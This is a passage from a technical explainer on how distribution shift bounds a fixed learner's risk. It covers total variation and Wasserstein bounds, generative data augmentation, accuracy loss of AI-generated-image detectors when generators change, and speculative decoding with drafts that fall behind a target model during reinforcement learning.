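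The contrast is greatest for curves, such as a year of temperatures, which in theory have infinitely many coordinates. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (Qi, Dai and Zhu, 2026) considers a generator of random Gaussian curves whose only flaw is that it makes every curve slightly too large, say by 1%. The TV is exactly 1, because a single curve has enough independent coordinates to determine its scale. W1 is at most 1% of the curves' typical (root-mean-square) size, and it shrinks to zero as the scale error does.

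### Decision boundaries

The 0-or-1 loss has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a classifier's boundary is at 0.005, and the points in the first row of the table belong to the class below it. Moving them from 0 to 0.01 raises the error rate from 0 to 1. If the points started closer to the boundary, a smaller move could raise the error rate by the same amount, so no finite $L$ is large enough.

One remedy is to use a loss that falls gradually. Many classifiers compute a score and choose a class by its sign. The *margin* is the absolute value of the score when the classifier is right, and minus that value when it is wrong. The *ramp loss* is 1 for margins of zero or less, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss. If the score has Lipschitz constant $R$ and each point keeps its label as it moves, then

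$$\text{new error rate} \le \text{old ramp risk} + \frac{R}{\gamma}\, W_1$$

However, correct answers with small margins now count as partial errors. Widening the ramp increases the first term and reduces the second.

For example, suppose the score is the input itself, so that $R = 1$, and the classifier makes no errors on the old data. Suppose also that, up to a distance of 0.3 from the boundary, each band of distances 0.01 wide contains 0.3% of the points. The old ramp risk is then $0.15\gamma$. If W1 is 0.01, the bound on the error rate is lowest at $\gamma \approx 0.26$, where it is about 7.7%. The error rate would be that high if all the points within 0.26 of the boundary moved just across it and the others stayed put. If instead every point moved 0.01 towards the boundary, W1 would be the same, but the error rate would be only 0.3%.

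*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier theory from the ramp loss to any Lipschitz loss. The result still doesn't cover a classifier that outputs only yes or no, because its output jumps at the decision boundary.

### The distance between inputs

The bound also depends on how one measures the distance between two inputs. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) notes that TV is the Wasserstein distance for the *discrete metric*, in which any two different outcomes are 1 apart. Any loss between 0 and $M$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $M$ in this metric, so the TV bound is a special case of the Wasserstein bound.

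Changing the unit from metres to centimetres doesn't change the bound, because W1 becomes 100 times larger and $L$ 100 times smaller. But the relative weights of different features do matter. If a table lists ages in years and debts in dollars, a difference of a few hundred dollars counts for more than any difference in age. Distances between pixel values have a similar problem. Shifting a fine checkerboard pattern by one square switches every pixel between black and white, although a person would barely see the difference.

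In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) compare features computed from images because they consider distances between raw pixels often meaningless. To convert a feature distance into an input distance, they assume that the feature map stretches or squeezes distances only within fixed limits. A map that discards details violates this assumption, and if the learner relies on one of those details, the risk can change even when the feature distance is zero.

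W1 has the advantage over TV that it can be estimated from samples, but this can take a great many of them. In the guarantee that Anjidani and colleagues use, the allowance for sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d \geq 2$ is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving this allowance would take about 1,000 times as many samples.

### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

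The Wasserstein bound also requires $L$. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard, so researchers usually settle for an upper bound, which they can get by combining the constants of the individual layers. Some components, however, have no Lipschitz constant. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual form of self-attention, a central part of transformers, is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

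In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture to avoid this problem and limited the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer correctly predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text when its Lipschitz bound was below 10. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary transformer, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. An $L$ that large would make the Wasserstein bound useless for any measurable shift.

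The true constant may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can. On one batch of text, the largest activation in the network with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The trade-off was milder for small image classifiers. Newhouse and colleagues trained one with a bound of 15.2 and another with a bound of 7,618.8, and both were about 45% accurate.

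Anjidani and colleagues estimate the constant from data instead of using a worst-case value. They compute how steeply the loss changes at each of a set of held-out examples and take a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile. This estimate is usable but could be much too small, and they state their final bound only for cases where it is at least the true constant. For example, the 0-or-1 loss is flat at almost every point, so the method would give zero, although the loss jumps at the boundary.

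### Changes in the labels

The distances so far compare distributions of inputs paired with their true labels. In practice, researchers often compare only the distributions of inputs. That distance stays at zero if the inputs don't change, even when the two labels swap for every input.

A bound based only on the inputs can fail even when the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Anjidani and colleagues bound the drift under covariate shift by $L \cdot W_1$ between the inputs, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the input while the label stays fixed. If a learner answers A for every input, its loss for a fixed label never changes, so $L$, and therefore the bound, can be arbitrarily small. But if the true label is A at 0 and B at 0.01, moving the data from 0 to 0.01 makes the learner wrong every time. The bound also requires the label probabilities to change gradually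 with the input. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) includes this assumption in its constant, which has one term for the model and one for the label probabilities. It also calls some steps behind the bound "very pessimistic" and recommends a different bound in practice.

Chen and Xia's bound is the sum of an input term and a label term. The input term is the input distance multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the input. The label term is the average label distance within the matched pairs multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the label. For the cross-entropy loss with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the sensitivity to the label is about 4.6. The sensitivity to the input is 100 times the Lipschitz constant of the model, so even a fairly smooth model can have a steep loss.

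The distance can also include the label. Qi and colleagues add a fixed amount to the distance between two outcomes when their labels differ. The general proof then applies unchanged, as long as $L$ is large enough to cover the effect of changing a label.

### Generated training data, class by class

When a generator produces examples for a requested class, one can compare real and generated inputs within each class. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, prove a bound of this kind. They mix a share $\alpha$ of generated data into the real data. Let $\pi_y$ be the frequency of class $y$ and $\varepsilon_y$ an upper limit on the W1 distance between its real and generated inputs. Then, for any fixed classifier,

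$$|R_{\text{mixed}}(f) - R_{\text{real}}(f)| \le \alpha L \sum_y \pi_y\, \varepsilon_y$$

The real-data part cancels, as in the TV bound for mixed data, leaving the factor $\alpha$. Within each class the label is fixed, so the Lipschitz bound applies to the inputs alone, and the last step averages over the classes. Working within each class avoids the problem of abrupt changes in label probabilities.

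The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the input, and that the generated data have the same class frequencies as the real data. This last assumption conflicts with the method's purpose, which is to add examples of rare classes. If the class frequencies differ, the bound needs an extra term, $\alpha M$ times the TV between them. In the paper's credit data, 22.1% of customers default, so generating equal numbers of both classes would make this TV about 0.28.

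A second theorem bounds the risk on real data of a classifier trained on the mixture. This risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most a term for sampling error plus a term for the generator's error. Abeykoon and colleagues give the generator term as $\alpha L \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest class distance, but their proof applies the first theorem twice, which gives $2\alpha L \varepsilon$.

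Qi and colleagues study replacing the real training data entirely with generated curves. They call a training method stable if moving one of its $m$ training examples by a distance $\delta$ changes the resulting risk by at most $L\delta/m$. Replacing all $m$ real examples with generated ones moves each by $W_1$ on average, so the expected risk changes by at most $L \cdot W_1$, however large $m$ is. In earlier theory based on TV, the penalty grew in proportion to $m$. If the risk after training on $n$ real curves is $C n^{-a}$, training on enough generated curves does at least as well when $W_1 \le (C/L)\, n^{-a}$. For $C = L = 1$, $a = 1/2$ and 100 real curves, $W_1$ must be at most 0.1. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that one can't compute the $W_1$ error of a trained generator, so this condition can't be checked directly.

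Abeykoon and colleagues tested whether a smaller distance helps in practice. They used two tabular datasets, one on credit defaults (30,000 customers) and one on types of forest cover (581,012 patches of land in seven classes). They compared an ordinary class-conditional GAN, a Wasserstein version, and SMOTE, an older method that creates examples by interpolating between neighbouring real ones. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on each kind of training data. The table shows macro-F1 scores at the highest augmentation strength. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

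| Training data | Credit: W1 | Credit: random forest | Credit: neural network | Cover: W1 | Cover: random forest | Cover: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | | 0.680 | 0.664 | | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| With ordinary GAN | 27,408 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.123 | 0.792 | 0.706 |
| With Wasserstein GAN | 3,715 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.107 | 0.792 | 0.655 |
| With SMOTE | | 0.687 | 0.643 | | 0.818 | 0.749 |

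The distance did not predict the scores. On the credit data, the Wasserstein GAN cut W1 by 86%, but the scores barely changed. On the forest-cover data, it had the smaller W1 but a worse average score than the other GAN at all four augmentation strengths. Abeykoon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two GANs, but their test could not have found one, because three random seeds gave them only three pairs of results, and with three pairs the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25.

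The experiments didn't test the theorem, so these results don't refute it. Abeykoon and colleagues didn't estimate $L$ or measure a fixed classifier's risk on both real and mixed data. A random forest has no Lipschitz constant anyway, because its output changes in steps. W1 on the credit data rose with the share of generated data, which Abeykoon and colleagues count as support for the theorem, but the theorem's $\varepsilon_y$ does not depend on that share.

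The effect of generated data can depend heavily on the learner. On the forest-cover data, the examples from the Wasserstein GAN lowered the neural network's score by about ten points but did not lower the random forest's, although both learners received generated data at the same distance from the real data.

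## How much accuracy do fixed image detectors lose when image generators change?

A detector of AI-generated images classifies each image as real or generated. Its developers train it on the output of existing image generators, and then new generators come out. The detectors in the following tests did not influence the generators, so each test is an open loop. Under the 0-or-1 loss, a fixed detector's risk drift is its drop in accuracy.

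Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 253,200 images for *AIGI-26*. Half are real, and half come from 26 generators (14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026), including GPT-Image-2 and Midjourney V7. They tested 15 published detectors with their original weights. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the images and tested them on the other 95%, keeping images with the same prompt on the same side of the split.

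Measuring the drift also requires the detectors' scores on the generators they were trained for. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, trained 11 detectors on 144,000 images from ProGAN (2018) and Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022). Ding and colleagues took most of their detectors from this benchmark, and their account suggests that they used its trained weights as well as its code. The table shows accuracy in percent, separately for real and generated images.

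| Detector | ProGAN: real / generated | AIGI-26, original weights: all | Real / generated | AIGI-26, retrained: all | Real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 99.9 / 95.3 | 52.8 | 96.2 / 9.4 | 84.8 | 83.1 / 86.6 |
| UnivFD | 97.9 / 98.9 | 52.9 | 54.8 / 50.9 | 78.5 | 77.9 / 79.2 |
| LaDeDa | 100.0 / 99.7 | 50.7 | 99.6 / 1.7 | 83.1 | 85.2 / 81.0 |
| AIDE | 99.1 / 95.3 | 49.7 | 99.3 / 0.1 | 87.1 | 86.1 / 88.2 |
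| SAFE | 100.0 / 99.9 | 50.0 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 57.9 | 59.5 / 56.2 |
| LTD | not tested | 50.0 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 87.1 | 76.4 / 97.8 |

Most of the original detectors labelled nearly every image as real, so they were right about half the time on this test. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) found that nine existing detectors did much worse on Chameleon, a new set of convincing generated images, and proposed AIDE to address this problem. On AIGI-26, however, the original AIDE recognised only one in a thousand generated images.

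Retraining raised AIDE's accuracy by 37 points but SAFE's by only 8. Ding and colleagues used each detector's published training settings without tuning them, so SAFE might do better with other settings. The retrained AIDE and LTD have the same overall accuracy, but LTD misses 2% of generated images and flags 24% of real ones as generated, while AIDE misses 12% and flags 14%.

### A moved threshold or lost features

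A detector scores each image and labels it as generated if the score is above a threshold. A new generator can cause errors in two ways. Its images may score lower than the old generator's but still higher than real ones, in which case lowering the threshold restores the accuracy. Or the scores of real and generated images may overlap because the features that used to separate them no longer do, in which case no threshold works well.

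*Average precision* helps distinguish these cases. Precision is the share of flagged images that are generated. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured each time a gradually lowered threshold admits another generated image. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have stayed near its old value if the new generators had merely shifted the scores. Random scores give about 50% when half the images are generated. On AIGI-26, no detector with its original weights exceeded 59.2%, and several were below 50%, which means real images tended to get higher scores than generated ones.

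A new threshold could not have restored CNND to the 97.6% accuracy it had on ProGAN. With an average precision of 59.2%, its accuracy could be at most 87% at any threshold. Reaching 87% would require a strange pattern in which about a quarter of the real images score above every generated image and the rest score below all of them. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives only about 57%.

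The threshold mattered more in a study of art detectors. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors, each a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, on human artworks and on images from two older diffusion models, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors, with the weights and thresholds unchanged, on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. To keep the subjects and styles comparable, they wrote the prompts from automatic descriptions of human artworks excluded from the training data.

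The next table gives the results before and after the change of generator. Recall is the share of generated images that a detector recognises, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Ordinary accuracy would also have reflected a label shift, because the share of generated images fell from two thirds in the old test set to half in the new one. As with the toxicity filters, the AUC measures how reliably generated images score above human-made ones.

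| Pretrained network | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% → 78.3% | 99.7% → 56.8% | 0.3% → 0.2% | 1.000 → 0.966 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% → 76.4% | 97.3% → 55.6% | 2.7% → 2.7% | 0.996 → 0.926 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% → 71.6% | 94.8% → 47.5% | 4.4% → 4.3% | 0.990 → 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% → 71.3% | 96.2% → 46.2% | 3.5% → 3.7% | 0.994 → 0.878 |
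| ResNet-18 | 92.6% → 66.9% | 92.9% → 41.9% | 7.7% → 8.2% | 0.978 → 0.796 |

The CLIP detector missed 43% of the new images, yet its AUC was still 0.966. This AUC alone guarantees that a better threshold existed. Suppose $B$ is the best balanced accuracy at any threshold. Recall then exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most $2B - 1$ at every threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false alarms, so the region above this curve contains a right triangle whose two short sides have length $2(1-B)$. This gives

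$$\mathrm{AUC} \le 1 - 2(1-B)^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{2}}$$

For the CLIP detector, $B$ is at least 86.9%, so moving the threshold would have recovered at least 8.6 of the 21.4 points lost. Finding the right threshold, however, requires labelled images from the new generator. For ResNet-18, the lower bound is only 68%, barely above the detector's actual score. If the two classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width, its best balanced accuracy would be about 72%, far below the original 92.6%, so most of its loss probably comes from features that no longer separate the classes.

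The drift also depends on the style of the image. On average, the five detectors recognised 34% of the new Realist images and 76% of the new images in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese prints with flat colours and bold outlines. The same change of generator would therefore reduce a detector's accuracy more on a website of realist paintings than on one of ukiyo-e prints.

### What the loss of accuracy implies about the distance

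As in Kua and Song's tests of image generators, a measured change in accuracy is a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance between the two data distributions. Half of the images in AIGI-26 are real, so if the real images had stayed the same, changing the generator could have lowered a detector's accuracy by at most 50 points. SAFE's accuracy fell by almost that much, from 99.95% on ProGAN's test set to 50.0% on AIGI-26. Its accuracy on generated images alone fell from 99.9% to 0.2%, so if the weights were the same in both tests, the TV distance between ProGAN's images and the generated images in AIGI-26 is at least 0.997.

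As with the slightly brighter pictures, this does not mean that the new images look very different from the old ones. It also does not show that the generators caused the whole change, because the real images changed too. UnivFD's accuracy on real images fell from 97.9% to 54.8%, so the TV between the two collections of real images must be at least 0.43.

Compression is another possible cause. Ding and colleagues saved all their images as JPEG files so that the file format would not reveal which were real. In tests by Li and colleagues, JPEG compression with the generators unchanged cut SAFE's average accuracy on generated images from 63.0% to zero and AIDE's from 67.0% to 1.5%, while both detectors still classified nearly all real images correctly. AIGI-26 uses much lighter compression, so the effect there may have been smaller. But SAFE had recognised 99.8% of images from FLUX.1 and 97.0%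 of those from Imagen 3, both fairly recent generators. It seems unlikely that SAFE would fail on 26 newer generators for separate reasons, so something the images in this test set share, such as the file processing, may be partly responsible.

CNND's low score is easier to attribute to the generators. In the earlier benchmark, it detected only 16% of FLUX.1 images and 4% of Imagen 3 images before compression, and compression slightly raised its average.

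The retrained detectors' accuracy also depended on the test set. When Ding and colleagues tested them on DailyBench, a separate collection of recent images, AIDE's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 52.3% and LTD's from 87.1% to 51.9%. LTD still recognised 94.0% of the generated images, but its accuracy on real ones fell from 76.4% to 9.9%. Both collections have a GPT-Image-2 subset, but LTD scored 91.6% on the one in AIGI-26 and 46.7% on the one in DailyBench.

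One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues cropped and resized the real images to match the formats of the generated ones. The retrained detectors may have learned to recognise traces of this processing, which would help them on AIGI-26 but not on other collections. Better prompt matching would not remove these traces.

The art study allows a cleaner comparison because the human images in both tests come from the same collection and the false-alarm rates barely changed. The CLIP detector's recall fell by 43 points, so the total variation distance between the old and new generated artworks is at least 0.43.

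### Detectors that hold up better

Some fixed detectors lose much less. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents FOX, a detector built on DINOv3, a vision network pretrained on images without labels or text. FOX's average AUC was 96.1% on 33 generators absent from its training data, 94.8% on the 21 of them released after June 2024, and 93.4% on the 14 released after December 2024.

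These groups overlap, which makes the decline look smaller. FOX averaged 98.5% on the 12 older generators, about 5 points higher than on the newest group. DINO-MAC, another detector based on DINOv3 and trained on the same data, fell from 97.6% to 85.6%. A third detector, SPAI, stayed at about 82%, but it was already weak on the older generators.

Most of FOX's decline comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein. Without it, FOX's average for the newest group would be 96.5%. On FLUX.2 Klein, FOX had an AUC of 53.6% and an accuracy of 53.8%, so its scores hardly separated the generated images from the real ones. DeFake, a detector with a much lower average AUC than FOX, reached 86.5% on the same images, so they still differed detectably from real ones in ways that FOX's features did not capture.

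Adobe's Firefly caused the other kind of failure, which a new threshold could have reduced. FOX's accuracy on Firefly was only 58.7%, but its AUC was 90.0%, so by the formula above, some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 77.6%. A new threshold would have done almost nothing for FLUX.2 Klein, but an engineer who saw only the accuracies might have treated both failures the same way.

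FOX's advantage comes partly from its pretrained network. Giakoumoglou and colleagues left several pretrained networks unchanged and trained the same kind of classifier on each one's features. On five older generators absent from the training data, the average AUC was 98.8% with DINOv3 and 88.1% with CLIP, the type of network that did best in the art study.

The detector's performance on unseen generators also depended on when training stopped. From the same training run, the team chose one version of the detector by its score on images like the training data and another by its score on Chameleon. Both had an AUC of 99.9% on images like the training data, but on the five unseen generators the first reached 95.0% and the second 99.7%. Testing on images like the training data could not have shown which version would do better on the unseen generators, and choosing by Chameleon required a separate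 set of labelled images.

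## What does speculative decoding show when the distance can be measured directly?

An image detector's loss of accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance, because most image generators don't provide the probability of a particular picture. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so we can calculate the exact TV distance between two models' predictions in a given context. In *speculative decoding*, a method for generating text faster, this distance determines how often a small model's proposed tokens can be used.

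A large language model normally runs its whole network once for each token. Much of that time goes into moving weights out of memory, so the processor often has spare capacity. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this capacity to check several tokens at once. A small *draft model* proposes the tokens, and the large *target model* computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. The method then accepts or replaces the proposed tokens so that the text has exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the target model alone. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) independently describes the same rule.

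### The acceptance rule

Let $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the draft and target models assign to token $x$ in a given context. The draft model samples a token from $q$, and the target model accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, the target model samples a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$ and discards the remaining draft tokens, because they were conditioned on the rejected token.

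Suppose the draft gives the words "fine", "cold" and "wet" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the target gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The target always accepts "cold" and "wet", but accepts "fine" only two thirds of the time. It therefore rejects a token with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the replacement is always "wet", the only word the draft proposes too rarely. The final probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as the target's.

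In general, the probability of acceptance is

$$\sum_x q(x)\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p, q)$$

The last step holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. The output follows $p$ because acceptance produces token $x$ with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and replacement produces it with the remaining probability, $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$.

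The rule couples the two models' next tokens so that they agree as often as possible. In *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) extend this to whole texts by proving that the expected number of rejections is the sum, over all positions, of the average TV in contexts generated by the target model. No other accept-or-replace scheme can have fewer expected rejections without changing the output distribution, unless it checks several drafts in parallel.

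With an average TV of 0.2, a text of 500 tokens would have about 100 rejections. The draft is still useful even though the TV between the two models' distributions over whole texts could be close to 1, because the target replaces each rejected token and the draft continues from there.

Leviathan and colleagues measured the overlap on 10,000 tokens written by each target. For LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, the acceptance rate was 57% with a draft model of 100 million parameters and 74% with one of 8 billion. The average TV was therefore 0.43 with the smaller draft model and 0.26 with the larger one.

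### From distance to speed

Suppose the draft proposes $k$ tokens per round and the target accepts each with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. The first $j$ tokens all survive with probability $a^j$. Each round also yields one token from the target itself, either a replacement or, if it accepts everything, an extra token at the end. The expected number of tokens per round is therefore

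$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

For $k = 4$, each round produces on average about 3.36 tokens at a TV distance of 0.2 and 2.31 at 0.4, so doubling the distance reduces the tokens per round by almost a third.

Leviathan and colleagues calculate the speedup by dividing by $1 + kc$, where $c$ is the ratio of the time for one draft token to the time for one target pass. If $c$ is 0.05, the two speedups are 2.8 and 1.9. A closer draft can give a smaller speedup if it takes longer per token. In their translation test without random sampling, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL accepted 75% of the tokens from a small draft and 82% from a larger one. The small draft made T5-XXL 3.4 times as fast, but the larger one made it only 1.7 times as fast because the larger draft took about five times as long per token.

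### A target that moves during training

In reinforcement learning, choosing a draft model becomes a drift problem because the target model keeps changing. The target writes answers to a set of tasks, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated target then writes the next batch. In the experiments reported in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), writing answers took 65–72% of the time per step, so generating them faster is valuable.

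In speculative decoding, the target model is the generator, and an unchanged draft model is a fixed learner with a loss of 1 for each rejected token. By the triangle inequality, one update to the target can change the rejection rate in a given context by at most the TV distance between its old and new next-token distributions, but small changes can add up over many updates. The overall rejection rate also depends on which contexts occur, and these change because the updated target generates different text. The system is still an open loop, since the draft affects the speed of generation but not the distribution of the generated text.

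Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FastGRPO*, observed this drift while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With a fixed draft, the average accepted length declined during training. When they instead trained the draft at every step on the target's latest answers, the accepted length rose steadily. They plot both curves without stating the values, but report averages from tests of conversation, code and mathematics of 3.68 tokens before this online training and 3.95 after it. Their system accepts a draft token only if it matches the token the target selects, so accepted length is not an exact measure of TV here.

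Training the draft model online added only 2–3% overhead, because the target model had already computed the signals the draft learned from. Across five models and three datasets, the complete system made training 2.35 to 2.72 times as fast. Part of this speedup came from scheduling, as the averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show.

| System | Speedup of generation | Speedup of all training |
|---|---|---|
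| Complete FastGRPO | 2.78 | 2.49 |
| With a fixed draft | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Without the scheduling | 2.43 | 2.21 |
| Ordinary decoding that drops finished answers | 1.51 | 1.47 |

(The 1.86 is the mean of the results on the three datasets. The paper prints 1.74, which doesn't match them.)

The scheduling adjusts the amount of drafting to the number of unfinished answers. Checking extra tokens adds almost no time when the processor has little to do, but it adds more when the processor is handling many answers at once. For example, a processor that can check 128 tokens in a pass without slowing down can check 4 tokens from each of 32 answers, or 16 from each when only 8 answers remain.

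The last row of the table matters most for judging the headline speedup of 2.5 times, because the baseline apparently keeps spending time on answers that have already ended. Stopping this makes training 1.47 times as fast without any draft. Compared with a baseline that has this fix, the complete system is about 1.7 times as fast. Online draft training still makes a large difference, raising the speedup of generation from 1.94 to 2.78 times.

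In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reported that Shanghai AI Laboratory used online draft training for its scientific model. The draft learns to predict four future positions by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergence and the TV. The weight on the KL divergence is $e^{-3a}$, where $a$ is the current acceptance rate. This weight falls from 0.55 at 20% acceptance to 0.09 at 80%, so training shifts from the smoother KL term to reducing the rejection rate directly. Acceptance kept improving throughout training. Generation became about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast, but the paper doesn't compare this with a fixed draft, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from the online updates.

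### When a fixed draft keeps up

Iso and colleagues made that comparison and found that a fixed draft can do just as well. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with drafts that proposed three tokens per round. One draft was trained on general chat data and the other on answers to the training problems. The TVs in the table come from solving the formula above for $a$, so they assume constant, independent acceptance.

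| Draft's initial training data | Updated online? | Tokens per round | Implied TV | Speedup of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | No | 2.88 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| Chat | Yes | 3.04 | 0.18 | 1.63 |
| Answers to the training problems | No | 3.32 | 0.12 | 1.77 |
| Answers to the training problems | Yes | 3.29 | 0.13 | 1.78 |

Online updates helped the chat draft but made no real difference to the other draft, even though that draft's target went from solving about 3% of the problems in a mathematics competition to about 33%. A model's abilities can evidently change a lot without a large change in its next-token probabilities, at least as measured by how well the draft matches them.

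This may also explain part of FastGRPO's larger gain. Its draft model was first trained on chat data, so online training had to adapt it to mathematics as well as keep it close to a changing target model. The falling curve for the fixed draft shows that drift occurred, but the difference between 1.94 and 2.78 reflects both drift correction and adaptation to mathematics.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, expect acceptance to fall most when the target changes quickly, such as early in training or after large updates. FastGRPO reports acceptance against training progress, although Gholipour and colleagues write that no method does. Its curves cover one model and one dataset, which is too little to show how quickly drafts usually become outdated.

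### Dynamic regret and path length

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Drafts Evolve*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, connect the speedup to the theory of online learning. In each round $t$, the draft has parameters $w_t$, incurs a loss $f_t(w_t)$ and then updates itself. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q(x)$ over tokens from the target. *Dynamic regret* compares the draft's total loss with that of a comparator $w_t^\star$, the best draft for each round:

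$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t^\star)$$

Ordinary regret uses one fixed comparator for all rounds, which would be a poor standard when the best draft keeps changing.

If $w_t^\star$ reproduces the target's distribution exactly, the difference in cross-entropy in each round is the KL divergence from the target to the draft. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average TV by $\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}_T/(2T)}$, and the average number of tokens per round is at least

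$$\frac{k+1}{1 + (k+1)\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}_T/(2T)}}$$

With $k = 4$ and an average regret of 0.08, the TV is at most 0.2 and the bound guarantees 2.5 tokens per round. Dividing by $1 + kc$ again gives the speedup.

How small the regret can be depends on the *path length*, the total distance that the best draft's parameters move:

$$P_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|w_{t+1}^\star - w_t^\star\|$$

For ordinary gradient descent, the regret is at most of the order of $\sqrt{T}(1 + P_T)$, so the average regret per round goes to zero if the path length $P_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Combining drafts with different learning rates improves the bound to $\sqrt{T(1 + P_T)}$, and the average regret then goes to zero if the path length grows more slowly than $T$. If reinforcement learning moved the best draft by the same amount at every step, the path length would grow in proportion to $T$, and neither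 bound would guarantee that the average regret goes to zero. A target that moves back and forth also has a long path, even if it ends where it began, because the path length counts every move the draft has to follow.

These guarantees need strong assumptions. The distributions must be independent and identical across the positions in a round, the parameters and gradients must be bounded, and the regret bounds rely on convexity, which neural networks generally lack, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption that some draft model matches the target in each round is just as important. If even the best draft model falls short, the regret can be zero while the target still rejects many tokens.

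The experiments keep the target fixed and change only the prompts, so they don't test the theory on a target that is still being trained. The new methods were up to 24% faster than earlier ones, not counting the time spent on updates. On finance questions, one of them generated text 1.55 times as fast as it did with a fixed draft, but the gain fell to 5% once training time was included. Running the updates on separate processors would avoid the delay but not the extra computation.

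### Why a stale draft does limited damage

Drift is unusually easy to handle in speculative decoding because verifying the draft model's output also produces training data for it. At each position it verifies, the target model computes a probability for every possible token, and the draft model can be trained on these probabilities. To update an image detector, by contrast, someone has to find out which of the new images are generated.

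A stale draft model also slows generation without affecting correctness. In experiments by Iso and colleagues, the target's accuracy followed almost the same curve with and without speculative decoding. Even if the target rejected every draft token, each round would still produce one correct token. With $k = 4$ and $c = 0.05$, generation would then run at 83% of its normal speed. The slowdown can be greater on a busy processor. When Iso and colleagues drafted text from repeated word sequences instead of using a draft model, generation ran at 50–70% of its normal speed, even though the target accepted some of the tokens. An engineer who notices the slowdown can turn drafting off.

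This protection depends on exact verification. Qian and colleagues also tested a method that drafts whole reasoning steps and uses another language model to judge whether each step means the same as the target's, so the output need not follow the target's distribution. With a fixed draft, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.0% on a set of school math problems and rose from 91.5% to 92.8% on harder problems. With online training, accuracy was 92.9% on the school problems and 91.4% on the harder ones.

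## How often should the learner be retrained, and on how much data?

Unlike the draft models in speculative decoding, most learners need fresh labels and a separate training run, so someone has to decide when retraining is worth the expense. One retrain is rarely enough, because a learner fitted to version 1 of a generator is a fixed learner once deployed, and the update to version 2 can change its risk by up to $M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2)$, however well the last retrain worked.

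### The data window

Recent data are the most relevant, but there are few of them. Older data are plentiful but out of date. Suppose that from one sample to the next, the risk of any model in the chosen class changes by at most $D$. If we estimate each model's current risk by its average loss on the last $r$ samples, the largest error in these estimates is roughly

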